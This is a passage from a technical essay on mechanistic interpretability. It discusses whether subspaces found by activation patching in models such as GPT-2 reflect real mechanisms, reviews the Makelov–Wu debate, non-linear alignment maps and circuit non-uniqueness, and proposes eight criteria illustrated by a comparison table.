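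They argue that such directions should therefore be common. Suppose two components communicate a feature along some direction of the residual stream, and an MLP lies between them. The MLP also receives the feature, and its nonlinearity distorts it. But in GPT-2 small, activations that were linearly separable before the nonlinearity remained largely separable after it, even within the dimensions that the output weights ignore, which provides the direction that varies. The dormant direction exists because the output weights can produce any vector in the stream, so some change in the hidden activation would write along the direction that the later component reads. Both directions can exist even if the MLP does nothing with the feature.

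Searching for a subspace in the residual stream is safer, because the stream carries everything that earlier layers have computed at a token. In the MLP experiment, the real signal bypassed the patched layer through the stream, and the patch added a second signal that overrode part of it. Patching the stream itself leaves no such bypass at the patched token.

### Editing a fact where it isn't stored

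Dormant directions may also explain a puzzle about changing a model's factual knowledge. In 2022, Meng and others introduced rank-one model editing (ROME), which can make a model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". It changes an MLP's output weights from W_out to

W_out + abᵀ

where a is a vector in the residual stream and b is a vector in the space of the MLP's hidden activations. For a hidden activation u, the layer now writes an extra (b · u)a. In effect, the edit adds a new reader b and a new write direction a. The old weights need not have responded to b at all.

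Makelov and colleagues prove that every patch along a single direction in an MLP has a matching edit. Patching from activation u_B into u_A along a unit vector v changes the layer's output by

((u_B − u_A) · v) W_out v

If a equals this vector and b · u_A = 1, the edit changes the output at that token by the same amount as the patch does. Unlike the patch, the edit also affects all the other tokens, but this made little difference to the answers of GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2.

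They also did the reverse, approximating ROME's edits with interventions along single directions. The edits and interventions were very similar in layers 20 to 35. But once they removed the part of each direction that the output weights map to zero, the interventions raised the new answer's probability by less than a thousandth of the possible increase.

Hase and others had already found that ROME can edit a fact in layers that don't seem to store it. We would expect this if an edit can connect information that the layer previously didn't use to an output that it didn't previously write. We therefore can't infer from a successful edit that the layer stored the original fact. This isn't a flaw in ROME as an editing method, since an edit is supposed to change the model.

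### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling any of this an illusion. Several of them had developed distributed alignment search and used it in the Alpaca study. They argue that a network's inputs produce activations in only part of the activation space, and that this part need not be perpendicular to the directions that later weights ignore. Even a genuine representation will therefore usually have a component in those directions, so relying on that component isn't a sign of error.

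Wu and colleagues illustrate this with the three-unit network, where everyone agrees that unit 3 carries the signal. That unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which the output weights map to zero, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patch from 5 into 1 using only the second part, the output is 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20 percent of the effect remains, so the faithful direction appears to fail the check.

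This calculation has a flaw, but correcting it doesn't make the check work. Wu and colleagues leave the second part at its length of 0.45, whereas projecting onto a line requires a vector of length 1. With the vector scaled to length 1, the patch gives 5, and the whole effect remains. (They say in a footnote that scaling would make the loss larger, which is incorrect here.) But the illusory direction also keeps its whole effect, because the output reads only along (0, 2, 1), and removing the ignored part leaves both directions along that same line. The check therefore can't distinguish the faithful direction from the illusory one in this network.

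The scaling problem doesn't affect the GPT-2 result, because the original code does scale the vectors, as Wu and colleagues note. The fall from 46.7 to 13.5 percent in GPT-2 shows that the patch relied on variation that the MLP never passes on. The toy example shows that this check alone can't identify a faithful direction. Comparing the patch with patching the whole layer is more informative, because it shows what the layer contributes when all its activations change together, as they do on real inputs.

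Wu and colleagues also regard the MLP result as a failure to find anything, because patching along that direction made GPT-2 predict the wrong name in only 4.2 percent of cases. The Alpaca study had reached about 85 percent even in new conditions. They add that the logit gap can be misleading, since a patch that lowers the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half the gap without changing the answer.

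GPT-2 is far from that example, though. Its average gap is about 3.5, which makes the right name about 33 times as likely as the wrong one. Removing 46.7 percent of that gap still leaves the right name about 6 times as likely. Makelov and colleagues point out that several heads together signal the position, so even an important component may be unable to change the answer by itself.

Wu and colleagues' own results support this last point. They repeated the search and got an interchange accuracy of 70 percent for the residual stream after layer 8 and 4 percent for the MLP. The attention output of layer 8 reached about 48 percent, but no single head in that layer scored above zero, and heads 6 and 10 together scored less than 20 percent. Someone who judged heads by interchange accuracy alone would dismiss these two, which are known S-inhibition heads.

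Both groups therefore agree that the position signal is in the residual stream, not the layer-8 MLP. Wu and colleagues think the low interchange accuracy was enough to show this, while Makelov and colleagues think further tests are needed.

The reply's objection to the experiments on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. The patch only had to make the model return the source prompt's answer, so it tested an uninteresting algorithm and gave no evidence that the direction would work for other facts. Training on many facts and testing on new ones would have been a fairer use of alignment search. This objection weakens the evidence from those patches, but not the analysis of ROME, which starts from edits produced by an existing method.

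### Idle parts or cancelling parts

Makelov and colleagues concede that nothing in the three-unit network itself makes unit 3 the true carrier of the signal. Its hidden layer is linear, so we can describe it in rotated coordinates without changing what it computes. They choose these axes:

d₁ = (1, 1, 0)/√2
d₂ = (−1, 1, −2)/√6
d₃ = (−1, 1, 1)/√3

In these coordinates, the hidden activation is (0.71x, −1.22x, 0) and the output weights are (1.41, 0, 1.73). Now d₁, the supposedly illusory direction, carries the signal. The component along d₂ has no effect on the output, and the component along d₃ is always zero. Unit 3 has the coordinates (0, −0.82, 0.58), so it is a mixture of the disconnected direction d₂ and the dormant direction d₃. The direction that is faithful in each description therefore looks illusory in the other.

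They respond that GPT-2 has boundaries that the toy network lacks. To make the MLP direction faithful in the same way, we would have to mix the MLP's coordinates with those of the residual stream that bypasses it. They think this would give a worse explanation, because attention heads and MLPs seem to do different kinds of work. This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that components are the right units of explanation.

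Even within those boundaries, we can describe the MLP another way. Patching the toy network along (1, 1, 0)/√2 raises the output by 4, and patching along (1, −1, 0)/√2 lowers it by 4. We could therefore say that units 1 and 2 contain two copies of the signal that cancel out, rather than that they contribute nothing. Wu and colleagues similarly compare the network to the formula x − x + x, which copies its input in two different ways. Exchanging the contents of the whole component can't distinguish these descriptions, because both predict no effect.

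Makelov and colleagues give several reasons to prefer the idle description. Almost exact cancellation between strong signals seems unlikely to be common. If every such direction counted as real, nearly every MLP between two communicating components would take part in the task, even though known circuits use few MLPs. The directions also exist when the weights are random. But Makelov and colleagues admit that they have no definition of the "true" mechanism to judge an explanation against.

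The remaining dispute is therefore mostly about what counts as a mechanism. Both descriptions predict the same output on every ordinary input. The idle description is simpler and explains why a random MLP would do just as well, so it seems the better account of how GPT-2 normally chooses a name. The cancelling description is more useful for predicting what artificial interventions will do. The two sides may be closer than the exchange suggests, since Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also co-wrote the 2024 conference version of the original paper.

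### When the map does the computing

The examples so far all involve linear directions, but causal abstraction doesn't require alignment maps to be linear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) ask what happens when any invertible function φ can replace the rotation. The exchange works the same way, except that the last step applies the inverse of φ instead of rotating back.

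They prove that any algorithm for a task can then be matched perfectly to any network, provided that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are;
- no layer loses information, so that different inputs always have different activations;
- in every layer, each possible answer has some activation that would produce it;
- the network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each of the algorithm's variables a place of its own, with at least one neuron left over in each layer;
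- the network solves the task.

The theorem covers the kind of exchange that researchers use in practice, in which the values arise from actual inputs, including inputs with earlier exchanges.

The proof works regardless of how the network reaches its answer, because φ can compute the algorithm's variables itself. Each activation identifies its input, so φ can in effect look up the input, calculate the value that a variable of the algorithm would have, and store it in one coordinate. The other coordinates preserve everything else. After an exchange, the inverse of φ only has to return some activation that leads to the answer the algorithm requires, and the third assumption guarantees that one exists.

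Some of these assumptions are idealised. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so two inputs could end up with the same activation. A model's final layer might also be unable to produce some tokens as its top prediction. Sutter and colleagues argue that real language models nearly meet both assumptions. They also prove that a transformer with random real-valued weights almost surely loses no information.

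They first repeated the earlier experiment on hierarchical equality to test whether training can find such maps. With linear maps, the match with the two-equalities algorithm again broke down by the last layer. With a nonlinear map, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, and even an untrained network reached more than 80 percent. But no map exceeded about 50 percent for an algorithm that stores the identity of the first object. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists for the trained network, so training must have failed to find it, perhaps because the map was too small.

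They then tried the indirect-object task on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm stored whether the second clause begins with the first or the second name, and used this to choose the answer. Interchange accuracy was perfect in randomly initialised models of every size. The two smallest models never learn the task, but they could still align the algorithm with these models after training, though less accurately. The largest model begins to learn the task around training step 3,000, yet an eight-layer nonlinear map reached nearly perfect interchange accuracy at every step.

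Untrained models don't solve the task, so these results fall outside the theorem. But they show that gradient descent can find a map that makes a network appear to follow an algorithm when the network can't give the right answers. In such cases, most of the ability must come from the map.

However, when Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing on the indirect-object task, interchange accuracy was low. The maps had therefore learned something about particular names, not a general way to exchange the order of any two names. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that it can be learned from limited data or will work on new inputs.

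Testing on new names would therefore have exposed these maps, but it didn't expose the misleading direction in GPT-2's MLP. That direction worked on new names because it used real information about name order, which the MLP receives but doesn't normally pass on.

### What a linear map rules out

A rotation can only choose new axes for information that the network has already put into a suitable form. It can't look up an input or calculate whether two objects are equal. So when a linear map works for one algorithm and not another, or in one layer and not the next, the difference is probably due to the network rather than the map. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the linear map's accuracy rose during training roughly in step with the model's own performance, while the most complex map's accuracy stayed almost the same throughout.

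Requiring the map to be linear gives only partial protection, because linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. Sutter and colleagues take this as a sign that even a linear map may learn some of the task. Linearity gives no protection against dormant directions, since the misleading patch in GPT-2's MLP was linear.

These advantages don't show that models store their variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think a particular feature is linear. Otherwise, researchers have to trade accuracy against the complexity of the map, and nobody has a principled way to do so. Researchers who train probes had the same debate earlier, because a powerful probe can also learn a task on its own, and they never settled it. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear hypothesis because the linear map closely matches the model's performance,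 but they say they can't justify this formally.

One possible justification is that no pretrained language model was yet known to store a causal variable nonlinearly, according to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), which appeared a month later. The weekday and month circles don't count, since they lie in linear subspaces. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences show evidence of nonlinear storage, so it is possible in principle. The lack of examples in language models is weak evidence against it, however, because most searches have used linear maps and would have missed them.

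The architecture gives a better reason to use a linear map, at least for some claims. Attention heads and single neurons read the residual stream linearly, apart from normalisation, so a linear map suits any claim that a particular head or neuron reads a variable. But if only many neurons together can decode a variable, a linear search could miss it even though the model uses it. A more flexible map might find it, but such a map could also succeed when the model doesn't use the variable.

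## Criteria for treating a subspace as part of a mechanism

The dispute over GPT-2's layer-8 MLP depended on what counts as a mechanism. Philosophers of science have debated this for decades, mostly using examples from biology. Their answers help specify what evidence is needed to support a claim about a subspace.

### What philosophers ask of a part

Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, take a mechanism to be a set of things whose organised activities are responsible for some phenomenon. One of their examples is a roundworm that backs up when someone touches its head. Only some of the worm's parts contribute to this. They argue that the worm has mechanisms for the things it does, but no mechanism as a whole. Similarly, we have to name a behaviour, such as choosing between two names, before we can say whether a subspace is part of GPT-2's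 mechanism.

In 2007, Craver proposed a test for separating the relevant parts from the rest, which he called mutual manipulability. To count something as a working part, it is enough to show that:

- it is part of the system;
- some change to its activity changes the system's behaviour;
- some change to the system's behaviour changes its activity.

Under the conditions that the explanation is about, patching the subspace must change the language model's answer, and changing the prompt must change the activation in the subspace. A biologist could run the same two kinds of test on a worm by stimulating a neuron to see whether the worm backs up, then touching the worm to see whether the neuron fires.

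*A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* summarises the main objection, from Baumgartner and Casini. An ideal intervention changes one thing independently of another, which is impossible if one of them is part of the other. Craver and colleagues agree that a whole can't cause changes in its own parts. They respond by describing a mechanism as a process from an input to an output, with its parts on the causal path between them. They also require the two experiments to match.

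This revision matters for subspaces because the misleading direction in GPT-2's MLP passes a loose reading of the original test. It belongs to the model, patching along it changes the answer, and reversing the order of the names changes the activation along it. But on ordinary prompts the information about name order goes no further than the MLP, so the direction doesn't lie on the path from prompt to answer. The two experiments also don't match, because the patch puts the MLP into a state that ordinary prompts don't produce.

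### Whether a part needs a location

Some philosophers require more of a part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) quotes Glennan's requirement that one should in principle be able to take a part out of a mechanism and study it in another context. The entry suggests that this is too strong for some short-lived parts of biochemical mechanisms. A subspace can't meet this requirement, although patching does something similar by copying the subspace's contents into another run.

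The requirement for a clear location is easier to drop. Craver and colleagues note that the scattering of light that makes the sky blue has a mechanism, but no well-defined object carries it out. They also allow a mechanism's causal path to branch, rejoin and contain backups. Their account does not rule out treating a pattern across many units as a part.

A more serious objection is that there are too many subspaces. A worm has a fixed number of neurons, but a 768-dimensional residual stream contains infinitely many directions, and the analyst chooses which to examine. Someone who searches enough of them may find one that behaves as required even if the model doesn't use it.

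The model's weights give a reason to choose some lines over others, because each attention head reads from and writes to particular subspaces regardless of the analyst's preferences. Merullo and colleagues found their inhibition lines by decomposing the heads' weights, not by searching for a line that changed the answer. But the weights don't fully determine the choice. A head's write subspace can have 64 dimensions, and therefore contain infinitely many lines, so picking out one of them usually also requires specifying a component that reads from it.

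The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another way to identify parts, which is to look for groups whose members interact more strongly with each other than with anything outside the group. Huang and Hahn's method for dividing the residual stream is similar, but it measures shared information rather than interaction.

### Eight criteria

**Coordinates.** A claim about a subspace should stay true under any change of coordinates that leaves the model's outputs the same. Testing this requires making such a change and repeating the whole analysis, because Yao and colleagues show that the procedure for finding a direction can also depend on the coordinates. For example, the result of training a probe with a penalty on large weights depends on how the activations are scaled.

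Wang's induction plane has a similar problem. Wang chose the plane using the distribution of a head's squared query weight over directions, and the changes of coordinates allowed inside the head alter that distribution. The measured effect of deleting the plane is still a fact about the model. This criterion prevents researchers from mistaking an arbitrary choice of weights for a property of the model, but many useless subspaces pass it.

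**Decoding.** A probe should be able to read the feature from the subspace on data that wasn't used to find the subspace. With 768 numbers per activation, a probe can easily fit accidental patterns in a small dataset, so the test should use new names and sentence templates. It should also include near misses because, as Beckmann and Queloz note, a direction that is active for the Golden Gate Bridge might represent bridges or famous landmarks in general.

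Decoding information from a subspace doesn't show that the model uses that information. Hu and colleagues give an example from human vision, where researchers can decode an object's category from much of the visual system, but only some of those representations predict how people categorise the object.

Replacing the activation's component in the subspace with its value from another input should change the model's behaviour as the proposed mechanism predicts. This criterion excludes features that the model represents but does not use, and effects that appear only after an unusually large change to the activation.

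The whole activation has to remain ordinary, though, not just the part in the subspace. In the three-unit network, the misleading patch gave the direction a value it takes on ordinary inputs but put the network into a state that no input produces. Patching the whole component as well helps expose such cases.

The prediction should also be specific. Hu and colleagues distinguish showing that a component matters from showing what it does. They recommend stating in advance where and when an effect should appear, and which later quantities should and should not change. Beckmann and Queloz cite a related requirement from recent philosophy, that the model must exploit a feature in a way that explains its success at the task.

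**Removal.** Removing the subspace should harm the behaviour more than removing comparable subspaces does, and it should spare unrelated abilities. This helps distinguish a specific role from general damage. The comparison subspaces should match in variance as well as dimension, because random subspaces of the same dimension are a weak comparison. In GPT-2 small, for example, deleting random planes barely affected copying, while deleting the plane with the most variance nearly abolished it.

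A removal experiment can understate a subspace's contribution if other components compensate, or exaggerate it if the disturbance spreads. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing a brain region disrupted singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to the region recovered. Part of the immediate effect came from the disturbance to other regions. The result also depends on the replacement value. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their activations with values from other inputs.

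If a subspace is part of a mechanism, researchers should be able to name components that write to it and later components that read it. They can test a link between a writer and a reader by changing only what that reader receives. Overlap between the two components' weights isn't enough to establish a link, because it is so common. This criterion comes closest to the philosophers' requirement that a part lie on the path from input to output, and it would have ruled out the misleading MLP direction.

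Finding the components does not show how they depend on one another. Hu and colleagues cite an experiment on mice preparing a movement. When researchers briefly silenced the planning region in one half of the brain, activity there soon recovered. When they silenced both halves, it did not recover before the movement was due. Either half could therefore maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Experiments on one component at a time would have missed this. Similarly, ablating only GPT-2's name movers gives a poor idea of how much copying matters.

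The subspace should be no larger than needed to produce the effect. Patching an entire activation transfers all the information in it, and patching a large subspace may likewise succeed because of information unrelated to the proposed feature. Researchers can test whether a subspace is too large by removing dimensions until the effect weakens.

The smallest sufficient size depends on the trained network as well as the task. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes 30 recurrent networks that all learned, with perfect accuracy, to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. The smallest group that carried this information had two units in ten networks, three in 19 and four in one. A group counted only if it passed an interchange test more than 90 percent of the time, so a different threshold could give different sizes. A small subspace also isn't necessarily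 genuine, since the misleading MLP direction has only one dimension.

**Generality.** The result should hold for other inputs and, if the claim covers more than one model, for other training runs and architectures. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing the examples that define a task with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. But it isn't always clear what should stay the same. Hu and colleagues cite work in which the algorithm remained fairly consistent across training and model sizes while the components implementing it changed. Similarly, a subspace could change while still playing the same role.

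Researchers should look for other subspaces that pass the same tests, because the first one they find may not be the only one. If they find any, they should look for an experiment that distinguishes between the candidates. This criterion is the hardest to meet because nobody can check every possible subspace.

### Thousands of explanations for a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether only one explanation can meet the usual standards. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

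They ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 circuits got every answer right. They then looked for ways to describe each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR. On average, a circuit had 536 descriptions that fitted its activations, for about 45,500 in total. They also tried choosing an algorithm first and searching for neurons that matched its variables under interchange interventions. With only two algorithms, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

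As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and their neurons.

The circuit counts exaggerate the problem, because two circuits that differ only by an idle connection are counted separately. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise added in training, so few experiments could tell the explanations apart. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations per gate fell, at least up to four gates. A language model's behaviour is much richer, which gives researchers more ways to test competing explanations, but the model also has many more parts that could form such explanations. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten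 zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that this lack of uniqueness is a shared cause of two familiar problems: explanations that fail on new data and results that change with small choices of method. It compares the lack of uniqueness to statistical parameters that data can't determine, but acknowledges that this is only an analogy for now, because researchers haven't explicitly framed interpretability as a problem of statistical inference.

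### Two circuits that share 4 percent of their edges

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a similar lack of uniqueness in GPT-2. They treated the model as a graph, with an edge from each component to every later one that reads its output. Their method uses gradient descent to search for a small set of edges that can perform a task when all the other edges carry zero. It then repeats the search with a penalty for reusing edges from the first set.

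On the indirect-object task, this gave one set of 1,158 edges and another of 1,289, each less than 4 percent of the total. Both sets produced the right name on every prompt, but they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1 percent of the edges found in at least one of them. Across 20 searches with the penalty, only 11 edges appeared in every set. Chen and colleagues conclude that a discovered circuit is one of many valid ways to perform the task, and that they are all active when the model runs normally.

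The first conclusion is well supported, but the second is less so. The two sets share about twice as many edges as the 46 or so expected from two random sets of these sizes, although Chen and colleagues describe the overlap as close to chance. All the searches found the same 11 edges, whereas twenty random sets would almost certainly have no edge in common. Those 11 edges alone are enough to produce the right name more than 90 percent of the time, so the searches consistently find something important.

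Another reason for doubt is that when the first set of edges was removed, the model chose the right name only 46 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The second set still had 1,193 of its 1,289 edges, so if it were an independent mechanism, it should have kept working. The second set must either depend on the 96 shared edges or work only when the rest of the model is inactive.

Chen and colleagues also reduced the 11 edges to a chain of three, which was correct 86.7 percent of the time. The chain runs from the input to the first MLP, then to the values of head 7 in layer 10, then to the output. The original study of the circuit classified this head as a negative name mover, which lowers the logits of names it attends to. With no input to its queries and keys, the head should attend equally to every token and so lower the repeated name's logit about twice as much as the other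 name's. That would explain how such a short chain can do the task, but the full circuit works differently.

Removing these three edges from the circuits reduced their average accuracy to 52.3 percent. New searches that excluded the edges succeeded only when Chen and colleagues separated prompts in which the right name comes first from those in which it comes second. They take this as evidence that no edge is indispensable. But if the right name always comes first, a circuit can output the first name without detecting which name is repeated, so the new searches may have succeeded only on an easier task.

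A stricter target also makes the circuits more alike. Chen and colleagues used another search method to find circuits that only had to choose the right name, and some pairs overlapped by as little as 6 percent. When the circuits had to match the full model's probabilities for every token, every pair overlapped by at least 34 percent.

Circuits with different edges may still implement the same computation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites a study that found this, but reports that its own alternative circuits were not functionally interchangeable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) mentions a parallel in biology, where different structures can perform the same function. When different circuits implement the same computation, a subspace could provide a more stable description. For example, if several S-inhibition heads write the same position signal, two circuits could include different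 heads and still depend on the same direction. Comparing the subspaces that alternative circuits use would help show how many of them describe different mechanisms.

### Sorting inputs by whether an explanation holds

An explanation may also be right for some inputs and wrong for others. An average interchange accuracy of 60 percent could mean that a subspace works moderately well on all prompts, or that it works perfectly on some and fails on the rest. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for distinguishing these two cases.

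In one method, researchers choose a candidate subspace for some variable and exchange its contents between pairs of inputs that the model answers correctly. They link two inputs if the exchanges in both directions give the answers that the proposed algorithm predicts. They then look for a large group in which at least 98 percent of the pairs are linked, and train a classifier to predict whether a new input belongs to that group.

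In one experiment, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answered questions such as who filled a cup. The proposed explanation was that the model finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. Only 24 percent of the pairs were linked, but the well-explained group mainly contained questions about the first three statements and the last one. When Li and colleagues selected new prompts by this rule, exchanges succeeded 90 percent of the time, and a classifier based on sparse-autoencoder features raised this to 98 percent. The positional explanation seems correct near the ends of the list and wrong in the middle.

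The method can also suggest how to correct an explanation. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to compute "(A and B) or C" and found a subspace that seemed to hold the final answer, with an interchange accuracy of about 0.78. The inputs split by whether "A and B" was true. When it is false, the answer equals C, so a subspace that holds only C appears to hold the answer. They added "A and B" as a separate variable, repeated the procedure and recovered the rest of the formula.

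However, high accuracy within a group can be trivial. For Llama-3.1-8B, Li and colleagues tested a subspace that was supposed to hold the language spoken in a city. Its accuracy was 14.3 percent overall but about 98 percent within groups made up almost entirely of English-speaking or Spanish-speaking cities. Exchanging the language of two English-speaking cities should leave the answer unchanged, so a subspace with no information about language would also score well. The logic task has the same problem when "A and B" is true, because the answer is then always true. Researchers should also report accuracy on only the exchanges that should change the answer.

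Choosing inputs because an explanation fits them also guarantees a better score on those inputs. Testing the classifier's boundary on new inputs guards against this. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a proposed explanation to start from, and that they tried it mainly on single-variable explanations.

### Which criteria are necessary

Hu and colleagues argue that the field needs a shared logic for inferring mechanisms from observations more than it needs new tools. They would treat the choice to study neurons, directions or circuits as a hypothesis. Researchers would then ask whether the model uses the information, what role the component plays, how the roles fit together and what stays the same across conditions. Researchers may then choose a different object of study based on the answers. Hu and colleagues add that every step depends on how one measures it, and they don't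 intend their principles as a fixed checklist.

The proposal makes it easier to identify which inference a study has skipped. But it includes no new experiments or thresholds, so it leaves open how much evidence is enough.

Three of the eight criteria seem necessary for the claim that a subspace is part of how a model normally produces some behaviour. The claim must not depend on arbitrary coordinates, ordinary changes to the subspace must have the predicted effect, and the signal must have a route from the components that write it to those that read it. If one of these fails, evidence of other kinds can't make up for it. Researchers can establish a route before they can name every component along it.

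Selectivity, size and generality are matters of degree. Decoding is mostly useful as an early check, because a subspace that passes the test of ordinary changes must vary with the feature. A large effect from removal is useful evidence but can't be a requirement, since a genuine part of the mechanism may have backups. It's never possible to rule out every alternative, but a claim is much stronger once the obvious ones have failed.

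Some researchers would accept a weaker criterion, on which an explanation only needs to predict a model's behaviour or help people control it. Méloux and colleagues describe this pragmatic position, which treats having several good explanations as no problem, and see it in part of Wu and colleagues' reply to Makelov and colleagues. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics are a precedent, since they describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

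The comparison with physics is limited because rival explanations of a network often disagree about the effect of some intervention. An explanation based on the misleading MLP direction, for example, correctly predicts the effect of patching along that direction, but not the effect of patching the whole MLP. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the interventionist view of causation, on which a causal claim concerns what would change if someone manipulated part of a system. On this view, the pragmatists and their critics disagree mainly about how many interventions an explanation has to predict correctly. Predictive success is enough for steering or monitoring a model if someone has tested the relevant predictions, but it isn't enough to show how the model normally reaches its answer.

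### Five candidates compared

The table applies the eight criteria to five examples from the earlier sections. The name-position direction in GPT-2's residual stream and the character-counting curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku have the best support. Both respond to ordinary changes as predicted, and researchers have identified heads that write and read them. The exact name-position direction is less certain, because the direction found by searching is only a partial match for the one calculated from the name movers' weights.

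The misleading MLP direction passes several of the easier tests but fails two of the three necessary ones. Deleting Wang's induction plane has a large effect, but deleting other planes can have a similar effect, and nobody has tested smaller changes to its contents. Swapping concepts provides good evidence for the J-space, but the J-space isn't a subspace in the usual sense, so its size is hard to judge. The entries for the Claude models assume that these models normalise the residual stream in one of the usual ways.

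| Criterion | Misleading MLP direction | Name-position direction | Induction plane | Character-counting curve | J-space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of arbitrary coordinates | Yes | Yes | Effect yes, selection no | Probably | Probably |
| Decodable on new data | Yes | Yes | Untested | Yes | Partly |
| Ordinary changes have the predicted effect | No | Yes | Untested | Yes | Partly |
| Removal does specific damage | Unlikely | Untested | Partly | Yes | Partly |
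| Known writers and readers | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| No larger than needed | Yes | Yes | Untested | Roughly | Unclear |
| Holds across inputs and models | New inputs only | Partly | Partly | Mainly one model | Two related models |
| Rivals ruled out | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |
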